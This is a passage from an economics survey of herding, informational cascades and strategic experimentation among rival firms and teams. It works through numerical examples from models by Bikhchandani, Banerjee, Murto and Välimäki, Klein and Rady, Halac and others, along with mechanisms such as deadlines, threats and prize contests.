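The 2025 revision, retitled *Information disclosure in preemption races*, has a more qualified result. If the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, the amount of disclosure does not affect welfare. If they disclose to different degrees, welfare is highest when the difference is greatest, and a rule that pushes all firms towards disclosure can lower welfare. When firms choose their own policies, a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best because it tends to lead only one of the two firms to disclose.

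The case for disclosure is strongest when duplicated research is the main waste and firms can't respond by rushing. If a drug company learns that a rival's compound is toxic, it can drop its own version. But if it learns that the rival has found no problems so far, it may invest sooner and on weaker evidence than it would have without that information.

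## Herding when only actions are seen

Even agents with no reason to hide what they know may learn little from one another if they see only each other's choices. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies agents who each decide once, in a fixed order, whether to adopt a new practice. Each agent has one private signal about whether the practice is good and sees all earlier decisions, but not the signals behind them or how the adoptions turned out.

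### When two choices match

Suppose adopting a practice costs 1/2 and brings in 1 if the practice is good and nothing if it is bad. Good and bad are equally likely at the start, and each signal is right 70% of the time. A favourable signal therefore multiplies the odds that the practice is good by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and an unfavourable one divides them by 7/3. An indifferent agent tosses a coin.

The first agent follows its signal, so the second can work out what that signal was. If the second agent's own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the signals disagree, they cancel out and the second agent tosses a coin.

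Suppose the first two agents both adopt. The third knows that the first signal was favourable, but the second agent may have adopted only because of the coin. Two adoptions have a probability of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 if the practice is good and 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 if it is bad, which puts the odds in its favour at 3.05. An unfavourable signal would lower the third agent's odds only to 1.31, so it adopts whatever its signal is. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from this choice, faces the same odds of 3.05 and also adopts, as does everyone after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which an agent's action no longer depends on its private signal.

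If the first two agents choose differently, their signals must have been opposite, and the third agent starts again from even odds. This happens with probability 0.21 for each pair, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten agents is only 0.04%. The cascade is wrong with probability

0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%.

The thousandth agent is therefore right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 70% it would achieve using only its own signal. If agents could see one another's signals, the majority of the first 101 signals would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

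The 24.7% figure assumes that indifferent agents flip a coin. If they followed their own signals instead, their choices would reveal more, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to 15.5%.

A small difference in the quality of the first agent's information can greatly affect how well later agents do. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second agent then defers to the first, as does everyone after it, and they are all right 71% of the time. If the first agent's signal is right only 69% of the time, the second follows its own signal, the third can learn from both signals, and later agents are right about 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in general that everyone from the third agent onwards does better if the first is slightly worse informed than the rest than if it is slightly better informed.

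Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached similar conclusions. In his introductory example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, and before getting any signals they all think there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of them then get a signal favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels out the first one's, which leaves the slight initial preference for A, and all 100 end up eating there.

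In Banerjee's formal model, agents choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which is correct, and some agents have no signal. He finds that in a large enough population, the agents might all agree, before knowing their places in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the example with 70% signals, if the first eleven agents chose without seeing one another's choices, each later agent would be wrong at most 8% of the time. The eleven would lose little, because watching others never raises an agent's chance of being right by more than about 5 percentage points.

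### Why cascades break easily

Followers add nothing to the evidence, so the odds are still 3.05 after a thousand adoptions in a row, as they were after two. Suppose a public test that is right 60% of the time comes out against the practice. The odds fall to 2.03, and an unfavourable private signal lowers them further to 0.87, so agents with such a signal reject the practice again. Even a test that is right just over 57% of the time, which is much weaker evidence than one agent's private signal, would break this cascade. A thousand good results that everyone had seen would easily outweigh such a test.

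Once a cascade has begun, all agents welcome public information. Before that, a weak public signal can leave some of them worse off, because early agents rely on it and their choices reveal less. Repeated public signals eventually correct mistaken cascades. In a calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues with private signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal along the way raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten to 0.98.

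They offer a village in New Mexico as a possible case of a cascade that reversed. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old corn, so the share of the village's 84 growers who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The share fell to 3% two years later, when the villagers decided that the hybrid tasted worse. This is weak evidence for a cascade, because the growers had eaten the corn by then, and that experience is enough to explain why they stopped planting it.

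### Signals without a limit

A wrong cascade can last in the binary example because no private signal is strong enough to outweigh two matching choices. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (1996) show that wrong herds can arise if and only if the strength of private signals is bounded. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, some agent will eventually receive one that outweighs the evidence from a wrong herd. That agent breaks away, and later agents can infer that its signal must have been very strong.

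This result distinguishes herds from cascades, which coincide in the earlier models. A herd forms when all agents from some point on take the same action, and it is a cascade if they would do so whatever their signals. When signals can be arbitrarily strong, a herd still forms but a cascade never does, because a strong enough signal would have made any agent leave the herd. The result concerns the long run, and very strong signals may be rare, so many agents can follow a wrong herd before one of them gets such a signal.

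In the published version, Smith and Sørensen (2000) also let agents want different things, and find that learning can stop without a herd, which they call confounded learning. Suppose some diners want a lively restaurant and others a quiet one. The same share of diners might go in whether the restaurant is lively or quiet, and later diners could then learn nothing from how many went in. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, a later paper, argues that economists have emphasised the strength of signals over preferences because they have mostly studied models with two possible states of the world.

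### How herding differs from free-riding

When agents free-ride, some evidence is never produced, whereas agents in a cascade already have the evidence. Ninety-nine of Banerjee's diners, for example, have evidence favouring restaurant B. A herder acts at once, without waiting for information or leaving others to experiment, but its action no longer conveys any information.

Paying agents to try the new practice would therefore not correct a cascade in which everyone already adopts it. Publishing their signals or their results would help. The assumption that nobody sees how earlier adoptions turned out is strong. If agents could see those results, a cascade of wrong adoptions would probably not last long. A cascade of wrong rejections could still last because nobody would be producing results, much as in the breakdown model, where agents who never start learn nothing.

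The fixed order also prevents free-riding. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if agents could choose when to decide, each would want to wait for someone else to go first, and the best-informed agent would lose least by going first. The others would then follow that agent, as they follow the agent with the 71% signal.

### Watching who stays

The agents in these models get one signal each, whereas an agent that uses a risky arm keeps getting new evidence. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2007), in *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems*, study two agents who learn in this second way. Both start on risky arms of the same type, and each sees its own payoffs but not the other's. Either can switch to the safe arm at any time but cannot switch back. In a 2004 draft, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of fishermen at night, who can count the boats still at sea but cannot see what those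 boats catch.

In every equilibrium, an agent leaves when its private belief, based only on its own payoffs, falls below a cut-off. While the other agent stays, this cut-off is lower than it would be for a lone agent, and it never rises. The longer the other stays, the worse an agent's own results must be to make it leave. But as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, an agent can't tell whether the others have had good results or have stayed only because they saw everyone else still there.

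The two agents can't keep each other on a bad arm forever, though. If there were a chance that one agent would never leave, the other would eventually learn nothing new from seeing it stay. The second agent would then be like a lone agent, and its own bad results would lead it to leave. On a good arm, there is a positive probability that both stay forever.

Agents cannot free-ride in the usual sense here, because they must either keep playing the risky arm or leave for good. If they could return, they would be tempted to leave and watch the others.

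### Exits that come in waves

*Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2011) studies the same situation with many agents and the conclusive successes of the exponential model. It also allows the risky arm to be good for some agents and bad for others, but the case where it is the same for all fits the exponential model's running example, with a discount rate of 5% a year. All agents start on the risky arm with a belief of 1/2.

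For the first 13.9 years no agent leaves, whatever its results, so the agents learn nothing from one another. By then, an agent without a success has reached the lone agent's cut-off of 1/3. Agents that have had a success stay forever. If all the other unsuccessful agents left at once, an unsuccessful agent would do better to wait a moment and count how many went. If none of them ever left, it would do better to leave. In the symmetric equilibrium, unsuccessful agents therefore leave at random moments, at a rate that keeps the belief of those who remain at 1/3. The good news that others are staying exactly offsets the bad news of an agent's own lack of success.

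This good news can be quite misleading. Suppose there are only two agents. When they reach the cut-off, an agent without a success thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that the other has had one. If both are still there ten years later, that agent has raised its estimate to 27%, but still thinks it much more likely that the other has had no success and is only waiting. If the arm is bad, both agents are certain to be in this position, and each stays partly because the other does. This can happen even if neither is bluffing, as agents sometimes do in the model of Renault and colleagues.

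Solving the model for this example gives the following.

| Number of agents | Average time spent on a bad arm | Chance that an agent gives up a good arm | Worth to each agent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 years | 50% | 56.25 a year |
| 2 | 20.8 years | 33% | 56.25 a year |
| Very many | 33.9 years | almost 0 | 56.25 a year |

Having others to watch makes agents less likely to abandon a good arm but keeps them longer on a bad one, and on average they gain nothing. They gain nothing because the others' presence becomes informative only once an agent is willing to leave, and an agent willing to leave can't expect more from staying than the safe payoff. If a very large group shared its results, it would learn the truth almost at once, and each position would be worth nearly 75 a year. *Learning in a Model of Exit*, an earlier version of Murto and Välimäki's paper, similarly concludes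 that in large groups almost everyone makes the right choice in the long run, but payoffs are far below what shared information would allow.

The information also arrives in bursts. When the first agent leaves, it reveals that it has had no success, and the belief of the remaining unsuccessful agents drops from 1/3 to about 1/5. Some of them may then leave too, and this further bad news can drive out others. Murto and Välimäki call this an exit wave. It ends when a moment passes with no exits, which restores the belief to 1/3, or when all the unsuccessful agents have left. If agents can react quickly, the wave takes almost no time.

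In a very large group on a bad arm, a wave of exits that starts just after the fourteenth year ends with every agent leaving half the time, and one that starts in the twenty-eighth year does so three quarters of the time. Waves also occur on a good arm, but almost all of those stop after a few exits. So an onlooker who sees several agents leave together can't be sure the arm is bad. The randomness also doesn't average out as the group grows.

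In the model of Rosenberg and colleagues, a single period can bring results bad enough to make any agent leave. In a large group, the number who leave after the first period therefore reveals the arm's type to everyone else. The waves of exit in Murto and Välimäki's model arise only when evidence builds up slowly, which seems the more realistic assumption for a new drug or a new market.

Neither model allows one agent's exit to change what the others earn. In many markets, firms that stay pick up the customers of those that leave, so a firm may stay in the hope of outlasting its rivals. The fact that it stays is then even weaker evidence of good results.

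## Experimentation when the agents are rivals

A company that loses a patent race learns that the invention works, but may no longer have the right to sell it. In most of the models so far, an agent's success changed only what the others knew. Among rivals, it also changes what they can earn, and this payoff externality can offset the temptation to wait or strengthen it.

### A prize that may not exist

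Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, modelled firms that compete for an innovation without knowing how hard it is to achieve. In their model, firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success, so they cut their research and may leave the race. At any given belief about the difficulty, each firm tends to invest more if it has more competitors. But a larger field also accumulates failures faster, so it may give up on a project while a smaller one would still be working on it.

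A rival therefore affects a firm both because its failures are bad news about the project and because its next trial may win the prize. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, determines which effect is stronger in a version of the exponential model where the first breakthrough ends the race.

Suppose two firms each earn s = 50 a year from their existing business. Research uses the resource that earns this income and pays nothing until a breakthrough. From then on, the winner's position is worth W a year and the loser's L. As before, r = λ, and each firm sees the other's effort and results.

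Consider a firm about to run the last trial before both give up. The trial costs it s per unit of time, and it has a chance λp of winning, which would raise its income from s to W. It stops when

s = λp(W − s)/r.

A planner for the two firms also counts what a breakthrough does to the loser, and stops when

s = λp[(W − s) + (L − s)]/r.

The two conditions give the same belief only if L = s, meaning that a firm that loses the race is as well off as it was in its ordinary business. The same holds with more than two firms, because the planner adds L − s once for each loser. Wu proves that the symmetric equilibrium is efficient when L = s and generally inefficient otherwise. The size of the winner's prize affects how long the firms should search, but not whether they search for that long.

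The table divides a total of 250 a year between winner and loser in three ways.

| Winner's position | Loser's position | Planner stops at | Firms stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 200 | 50 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 250 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 or lower |

If the firms share equally, neither would start research at a belief of 1/2, although a planner would have both do research. Each would rather keep its 50 a year and collect 125 when the other succeeds. This case might describe an industry where patents are weak and everyone can copy.

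In the last row, the loser's existing business becomes worthless. If the firms stop at 1/4, then at a belief of 1/3 the race is worth only 48.9 a year to each of them, less than the 50 each would have if both gave up. Neither gives up, because a firm that stops alone still loses its business if its rival wins. As long as each expects the other to go on, both may therefore continue below 1/4, where a firm without a rival would stop, down to a belief of 1/5.

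The prize motive therefore outweighs free-riding when a rival's success would leave a firm worse off than it is today, while free-riding is the stronger motive if that success would leave it better off. A large prize for the winner is not enough to make a race excessive. In the middle row, the winner gets four times as much as the loser, but the firms still do what is best for them jointly because the loser can return to a business worth as much as before.

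Besanko and Wu (2013), in *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning*, had earlier distinguished in a similar way between discoveries that help other firms and discoveries that hurt them. When a discovery helps the others, competing firms invest no more than firms that do research together. When it hurts them, cooperation leads to the same amount of research or less and may lower social welfare. A planner who counts only the firms' interests would favor the cut in research, but customers might have gained from the extra research.

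### Two routes to the same prize

The alternative to the risky arm matters too. In these races, a firm that stops experimenting goes back to a known income. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, instead let two firms choose between an established research method and a new one, both aimed at the same breakthrough. The established method succeeds at a known rate, while the new one is either faster or useless, and is the same for both firms. Since the firms can't leave the race or put more resources into it, the only mistake they can make is choosing the wrong method.

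Equally able firms make the right choice in the only Markov perfect equilibrium, no matter how strong the patent is. Das and Klein contrast this with Besanko and Wu's model, where each firm's success hurts the others and firms experiment too much.

Firms of unequal ability duplicate too much work on the new method. Suppose the established method succeeds once a year on average, and a good new method succeeds 2.5 times a year for the stronger firm and twice a year for the weaker. The new method then gives the stronger firm a higher chance of immediate success than the established one when the belief that it is good is above 0.4, and the weaker firm when that belief is above 0.5. A cartel of the two would switch the weaker firm to the established method before the belief fell to 0.5, because the weaker firm's failures make the stronger firm give up on the new method sooner. If the firms compete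 and the patent is strong enough, the weaker firm instead continues with the new method below 0.5, even though this lowers its own chance of success, because further failures will discourage its stronger rival.

Das and Klein find that a breakthrough is expected soonest when patents have an intermediate strength, at which the weaker firm switches at exactly 0.5. They suggest this may explain why drug research became less productive after an international agreement strengthened patents from 1995. They also cite studies in which stronger patents did not raise innovation, but many other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

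*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) models a winner-takes-all race in which firms must complete two stages and don't know at the outset whether the project is viable. Firms may experiment too much when the product's value is relatively low, but stop too early when it is high. One plausible reason they stop early is that a firm that completes the first stage shows its rival that the project can work.

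### When failures thin out the field

Research often takes years to produce results, and a firm may have to invest before it knows what its rivals have found. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study how this delay affects a race. They start with the example of the search for planets around other stars. A doctoral student who took up the topic in the early 1980s faced the risk that no such planets existed and the risk that one of the teams already searching might find one first. By the time Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, a decade of searching had turned up nothing. That made success look less likely, but it had also driven away many competitors. Queloz and his supervisor Michel Mayor found a planet in 1995 and later received a Nobel Prize for it.

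In the model, investors arrive one after another, and each decides once how much to put into a risky technology. Results become public after a fixed lag, and only the first success earns anything. An investor gets nothing if the technology is bad or if an earlier investment that is still awaiting its result succeeds.

News that an earlier trial failed makes a project look worse, but it can't hurt a newcomer's chances of winning, because the newcomer could win only if that trial failed. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the innovation is feasible, and one earlier trial, whose result is not yet known, would succeed half the time if it is. The chance that the innovation is feasible and the prize will still be available is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the earlier trial fails, the newcomer's estimate that the innovation is feasible drops to 0.25. But nobody is ahead of the newcomer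 any more, so the chance that the innovation is feasible and the prize is available rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

Further investment by others reduces a newcomer's chances until the results are in. In one of Klein and colleagues' numerical examples, the lag is one unit of time, say a year, and the starting belief is 0.4. Everyone invests fully for the first 0.48 years. By then so many results are outstanding that a further investment would barely cover its cost, and nobody invests for the rest of the year. When the first failures come in, investors return, putting in 40% of their resource at first and then gradually less, until the next break begins after 1.48 years. An investor who arrives after 1.2 years invests with a belief of only 0.37, even though one who arrives after 0.6 years with a belief of 0.4 does not. The breaks disappear if the lag is short enough or the investors are optimistic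 enough at the start. In this example, a starting belief of 0.58 would be enough.

Klein and colleagues compare this with a funding agency that directs all the investors and collects the prize. The agency invests the same total amount, because in both cases investment continues as long as the belief is above the level at which a trial without competition would pay. But the investors put about two thirds of the total into the first half-year, while the agency would hold some of that back until it saw the early results, to avoid paying for trials that might duplicate a success. Without a lag, waiting would provide no extra information, and the investors would invest exactly as the agency would.

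Free-riding plays no part in this result, because each investor has only one chance to act and can't postpone it. Klein and colleagues also let investors choose when to invest. If the lag is long, investment then comes in bursts, one lag apart, until the investors are too pessimistic to continue. The paper cites data in which American firms alternate between periods without research spending and sharp increases. This pattern fits the model, but large indivisible projects or irregular funding could also produce it.

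### When one firm's success proves the other wrong

The rivals so far have had the same type of risky arm. But two drug companies may hold opposing hypotheses about a disease, one that a virus causes it and the other that a bacterium does. Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, study two agents who know that exactly one of their risky arms is good. The agents are rivals only in their hypotheses, because one agent's success takes no income from the other. The other agent learns that its own risky arm is bad and uses the safe one.

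Let p be the probability that firm 1's arm is good, so that firm 2's is good with probability 1 − p. If the firms put k₁ and k₂ of their resource on their risky arms and neither has a success, the belief changes by

dp = −(k₁ − k₂)λp(1 − p)dt.

A failure by one firm now encourages the other. If both work equally hard without success, the effects of their failures cancel out and the belief does not change.

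Unlike two equal agents with arms of the same type, these firms can always both use simple cut-offs in equilibrium. As one firm becomes more optimistic about its own arm, the other becomes more pessimistic about its own, so the second firm produces no more free information than before and usually less. A firm that is willing to work at one belief is therefore willing to work at any belief more favourable to its own arm.

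The firms' behavior depends on how much better a good risky arm is than the safe one. When the safe payoff is 50 and r = λ, Klein and Rady's formulas give three cases, with cutoffs at g = 75 and g = 100.

If a good arm pays 70, a lone agent will use its arm only if it believes the probability that the arm is good is at least 0.556. When the firms start at even odds, neither works and they never learn which of them was right. A planner would also keep both firms idle. Neither firm's work has any value to the other, because one firm's failures could never make the other optimistic enough to start.

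If a good arm pays 90, a lone firm would keep working until its belief that the arm is good fell to 0.385, while a myopic one would stop at 0.556. Near even odds, each firm wants to work only if the other rests. In one equilibrium, the firm with the better chance works until its chance falls to 1/2. If the firms act in short rounds, they then roughly take turns until one succeeds.

If a good arm pays 120, both firms work whenever each believes its own arm has at least a 0.417 chance of being good, which is the myopic cut-off. They act myopically because when a firm joins a working rival, beliefs stop changing until someone succeeds, so the firm learns nothing useful from its own trials. A planner would have both firms work over a wider range, whenever the less promising arm has at least a 0.345 chance of being good, because an earlier success by either firm also helps the other choose the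 right arm.

At the two higher payoffs, free-riding can therefore slow the search but doesn't end it. The firms can't both be pessimistic, since bad news for one is good news for the other, so at least one always has reason to continue. Klein and Rady prove that in every Markov perfect equilibrium, the firms are as likely to eventually learn the truth as they would be under a planner. By contrast, when the arms are of the same type and successes are conclusive, agents abandon good arms too often.

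The disease might also have a genetic cause, in which case both firms are wrong. Failures then make both firms more pessimistic at the same time, and they may give up before they know the answer. Even so, Klein and Rady construct cut-off equilibria in which the firms give up without an answer no more often than they would under a planner.

They suggest that an adversarial arrangement may suit courts and medical research, where uncovering the truth matters a great deal. The argument assumes that both sides' results are public. It is weaker if a litigant can withhold unfavourable evidence, just as a firm might keep quiet about a dead end. It also assumes that there is no shared prize. According to Das and Klein, an earlier model by Chatterjee and Evans (2004) has two firms compete for one prize by choosing between two projects. If the projects differ in cost, the firms may explore one of them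 too much or too little, depending on their initial beliefs.

### When there is room for only one

Agents may also compete for the fallback rather than the prize. *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion* (Thomas, 2021) studies two agents who each have their own risky arm but share one safe arm that only one of them can use at a time. The risky arms are independent, so an agent learns nothing about its own arm from the other's results. In an earlier version, Thomas gives the example of two new employees who don't yet know whether they are good at a task. Either can settle for a smaller, certain reward by asking a manager for help, but the manager can help only one of them.

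Suppose an agent that takes the safe arm can never leave it. With the payoffs of the running example (s = 50, g = 100, r = λ), an agent with a safe arm to itself would experiment down to a belief of 1/3. If two equally optimistic agents compete for one safe arm, the one that fails to get it must use its risky arm forever, which is worth 100p a year. This is less than 50 when p is below 1/2, so each agent then wants to claim the safe arm just before the other. This makes the first exit earlier, until one of them leaves at a belief of 1/2, the myopic cut-off. Neither gives any value to learning, because an agent that stays to learn may find the safe arm taken.

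A planner would instead keep both agents experimenting for longer than a lone agent would, down to a belief of 0.293. While both are still trying their risky arms, one may succeed and leave the safe arm to the other. Once one agent takes the safe arm, the other can no longer fall back on it.

If agents can leave the safe arm, the one more optimistic about its own risky arm takes the safe one first, even though a myopic agent on its own would prefer the risky arm at that belief. Its rival then has to keep experimenting. If the rival succeeds, it will never want the safe arm again, so the optimistic agent can experiment knowing that the safe arm will stay available. If the rival keeps failing, the optimistic agent eventually returns to its risky arm, even when this means losing the safe one for good. Thomas calls the benefit of occupying the safe arm a strategic option value because it comes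 partly from making the rival experiment.

Queues combine this kind of rivalry with learning from others. In *Strategic experimentation in queues* (Cripps and Thomas, 2019), agents line up for a server that either works at an uncertain pace or doesn't work at all. Each agent sees how the queue moves only after arriving, and must decide how long to wait. The agents ahead delay everyone behind them, but they have also watched the server for longer. When one of them gives up, the queue shortens and the server looks less likely to work. Cripps and Thomas find that agents typically abandon the queue in large groups, even when the server works. This pattern resembles the exit waves among agents who watch one another leave a risky arm, although those agents did not hinder one another.

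In the table, the efficient level is the one that maximises the rivals' joint payoff, and going first means using the risky arm before the others do.

| Type of rivalry | Effect on the incentive to go first | Experimentation compared with the efficient level |
|---|---|---|
| Losers gain from a rival's success | Weaker, since waiting pays | Below |
| Losers keep exactly what they had | Prize motive and free-riding balance | Equal |
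| Losers end up worse off than before | Stronger, since waiting is dangerous | Above |
| Two methods for one prize, unequal firms | Stronger for the less able firm | Above |
| One prize, results arrive late | Strong at first, weak while many results are outstanding | Equal in total, but too early |
| Opposed hypotheses, no shared prize | Strongest for the firm whose hypothesis looks better | Equal at low stakes; often too slow at higher stakes, but the truth emerges equally often |
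| One safe place, final choice | Weaker, since the safe place may go to the rival | Below |

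## Arrangements that correct free-riding

Rivalry exactly offsets free-riding only by coincidence. Agents or an outsider can also change the agents' incentives deliberately, mainly through threats, deadlines, contests, control of information and payments for trials.

### Threats to stop experimenting

Agents restricted to Markov strategies cannot punish one another for shirking. Hörner and colleagues drop this restriction and find that free-riding can disappear entirely if payoffs contain informative Brownian noise.

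In this arrangement, agents can change arms only at short, regular intervals. In the normal phase, everyone uses the risky arm until the belief that it is good falls almost to the planner's cut-off. If one agent shirks, a punishment phase begins, in which everyone uses the safe arm unless they are almost certain that the risky arm is good. A public random draw then decides when the normal phase resumes. If an agent breaks the rules of the punishment phase, that phase lasts longer.

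In the symmetric Markov equilibrium of the Brownian example, two agents stop experimenting when their belief falls to 0.317, whereas a planner would continue until 0.276. At a belief of 0.3, if both continue as the planner would, each agent's position is worth about 50.15 a year after its own costs. An agent that shirks gets 50 a year from then on, because its partner stops too. Each agent therefore in effect decides for both, and weighs the same costs and benefits as the planner.

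The threat is credible because when the belief is below 1/3, neither agent wants to experiment if the other does not. A shirker could escape the punishment only if its partner's last trial raised the belief above 1/3, where an agent is willing to continue alone. If the agents can react within a month, the chance of this is about 1%.

Agents gain less from cooperating as their belief approaches the planner's cut-off, but shirking also saves them less if the others react faster. As with very short trials in the Brownian model, the saving shrinks faster than the value of the information lost, so fast enough reactions deter shirking at any belief above the planner's cut-off.

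Threats are less effective when agents learn from rare but very informative successes. Just above the belief at which the group will stop, the group ends the experiment after a short period without a success, whether or not anyone has shirked. The punishment therefore matters only after a success, and by then the shirker may be optimistic enough to use the risky arm alone. In an example with five agents, a success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by five. At the planner's cut-off of 0.27, it would raise the belief to 0.65, above the lone agent's cut-off of 0.455. Agents stop at 0.40 in the best equilibrium with threats and at 0.45 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. At a belief of 0.45, threats achieve just over half of the planner's possible gain over the lone agent's payoff.

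Full efficiency requires that a success at the planner's cut-off leave the belief no higher than the lone agent's cut-off. This is impossible if a success multiplies the odds by at least the number of agents. When a single success is conclusive, threats cannot extend the search. Hörner and colleagues conjecture that threats would achieve full efficiency when news comes from failures. At the planner's cut-off, a short trial leaves the risk too high for a lone agent whether or not a failure occurs, so the punishment would always be credible.

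The agents don't need an outside operator, but they must see one another's effort, react quickly and agree on what counts as shirking. They must also punish a shirker even though forgiving him would leave them all better off. Even then, the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate. In the Brownian example with ten agents at a belief of 0.4, it allows any average payoff between the lone agent's 51.3 and the planner's 59.8.

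### Deadlines for teams

Agents can't punish shirking they don't see. In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study a team whose members can't observe each other's effort on a project that may never succeed. They find that free-riding makes members procrastinate as well as work less. Effort declines over time but never stops, and a larger team takes longer to succeed.

For example, suppose two partners think there is a 1/2 chance that their project is feasible. Full effort costs a partner 25 a year and, if the project is feasible, produces one success a year on average. Each success pays 100 to both partners, whoever achieves it, and both discount at 5% a year.

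Suppose one partner considers delaying some of its work. A year of effort has an expected return of 50 at the start, or 25 after costs, so delaying it by a year loses 5% of 25, or 1.25. But the other partner may succeed in the meantime, which would save the first partner the cost of 25. If the other works at a fraction k of full effort, this expected saving is 0.5 × 25 × k, or 12.5k. The loss and the saving are equal at k = 0.1, so each partner works at a tenth of its capacity, although either would work at full effort alone. With ten partners, any nine together supply a tenth of one partner's full effort, so the whole team does little more than half as much work as the team of two.

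A deadline removes the option of working later. If the project must end after a little over five months, both partners work at full effort from the start. The gain in this example is small. Each partner's position is worth 19.7 at the start, compared with 19.4 without a deadline and 25.0 under a planner. The partners work faster, but their chance of ever completing a feasible project falls from 67% to 58%.

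Whoever sets the deadline must know roughly how difficult the project is and must refuse to extend it. When the five months are over, the partners still think there is a 30% chance that the project is feasible, so further work would return an expected 30 a year for a cost of 25. They would like more time, and if they expected to get it, they would work less from the start.

Bonatti and Hörner conclude that better monitoring does not necessarily help, which fits the exponential model, where visible shirking is rewarded.

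A deadline can also discourage partners from sharing news. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and deadlines*, study partners who contribute to a common project and privately observe their own successes. Unsuccessful partners free-ride while the deadline is far away, but once it is near, successful partners stop reporting their successes so that the others will keep working.

Contracts may make a deadline unnecessary. Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, finds that deadlines don't help a team that can adjust its effort frequently and write optimal contracts, which may have to treat members differently. In Wu's model, a contract can restore efficiency by guaranteeing the losers the right amount, even if nobody can observe effort. If the contract can't depend on who made the breakthrough, it can depend on how hard each agent was working when the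 breakthrough happened.

### Contests that hide successes

A sponsor may want an innovation from contestants who have no use for it. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations, and tested the entries on data the contestants didn't have. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) study how such a sponsor should divide a fixed prize and what it should announce during the contest.

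The sponsor wants only one success and doesn't know whether the innovation is feasible. Contestants work unseen, at a cost c per unit of time, and if the innovation is feasible, each succeeds at rate λ. The obvious design is to announce the first success at once and give the winner the whole prize w. Since losers get nothing, nobody gains by waiting for someone else to succeed. But as long as there is no announcement, every contestant knows the others have failed, and they all stop when the probability they assign to the innovation being feasible falls to c/(λw).

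The alternative is to reveal nothing until a deadline and then divide the prize equally among all who have succeeded. With two contestants, this produces a success more often if

λw/2 > c.

Suppose the prize is 100, effort costs each contestant 25 a year, and the innovation, if feasible, takes a contestant one year on average. Both contestants initially think there is a 1/2 chance that it is feasible. The example ignores discounting, as Halac and colleagues do. If the first success is made public and wins the whole prize, both contestants stop after 6.6 months without a success, when their estimate of that chance has fallen to 1/4.

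If the contest hides successes instead, a contestant who has failed for 6.6 months thinks there is a 15% chance that the other has succeeded. If the other has also failed, the chance that the innovation is feasible is 1/4, and further work returns 25 a year, which equals its cost. If the other has succeeded, the innovation is certainly feasible, and further work returns 50 a year even though the prize is shared. The expected return is therefore above the cost, so the contestant continues. Both now work for 8.3 months, and the probability of finding a feasible innovation rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

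Hiding successes without sharing the prize would backfire. A contestant would earn nothing if the other had already succeeded, so after 6.6 months the expected return would be only 21 a year. Sharing the prize without hiding successes wouldn't help either, because contestants would do extra work only after someone had succeeded, when the sponsor no longer needed it.

With more than two contestants, the sponsor should hide all successes and share the prize equally if λw/N > c, and should announce the first success and give the winner the whole prize if λw/2 < c. Between these cases, the sponsor should share the prize equally but announce when n contestants have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least c. Halac and colleagues prove this for contests that never give a later success a larger share than an earlier one and whose announcements go to everyone and don't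 depend on chance, but they don't rule out better designs outside this class.

To choose between the designs, the sponsor needs to know the cost of effort and the success rate, but it doesn't need to track contestants' beliefs during the contest. It must be able to verify successes and keep them secret. A contestant who revealed a success to discourage rivals would instead make them work harder if the success rate times an equal share of the prize exceeds the cost of effort (λw/N > c). Waiting until the deadline to learn the results hurts a sponsor that needs them early. If the prize can equal the innovation's full value to society, the public winner-takes-all contest is efficient, so hiding successes and sharing the prize are useful mainly when the sponsor can't afford to pay that much.

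Halac and colleagues apply the argument to patents. Until 2013, the United States gave priority to the first inventor rather than the first to file. Inventors could delay filing, which kept successes hidden, and disputes over who was first often ended in an agreement to share the rights. Halac and colleagues suggest that these features may have encouraged some research, though they acknowledge that their model doesn't match the patent system exactly.

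### Recommendations to try the untested option

Someone who will use an option only once gains nothing from information that arrives afterwards. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) and Che and Hörner (2018) study recommendations that send some of these users to an untested option. Halac and colleagues list this work among studies of how partial disclosure can improve what a group learns.

Suppose users arrive one at a time and know their place in the queue. The safe option yields 50. The untested option yields 100 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and a single trial reveals which. If users believe it has a 40% chance of being good, its expected value is only 40, so none will try it unprompted. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the operator has learned from its own test whether the option is good. If the operator published everything it knew, there would be a 90% chance that nobody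 ever found out.

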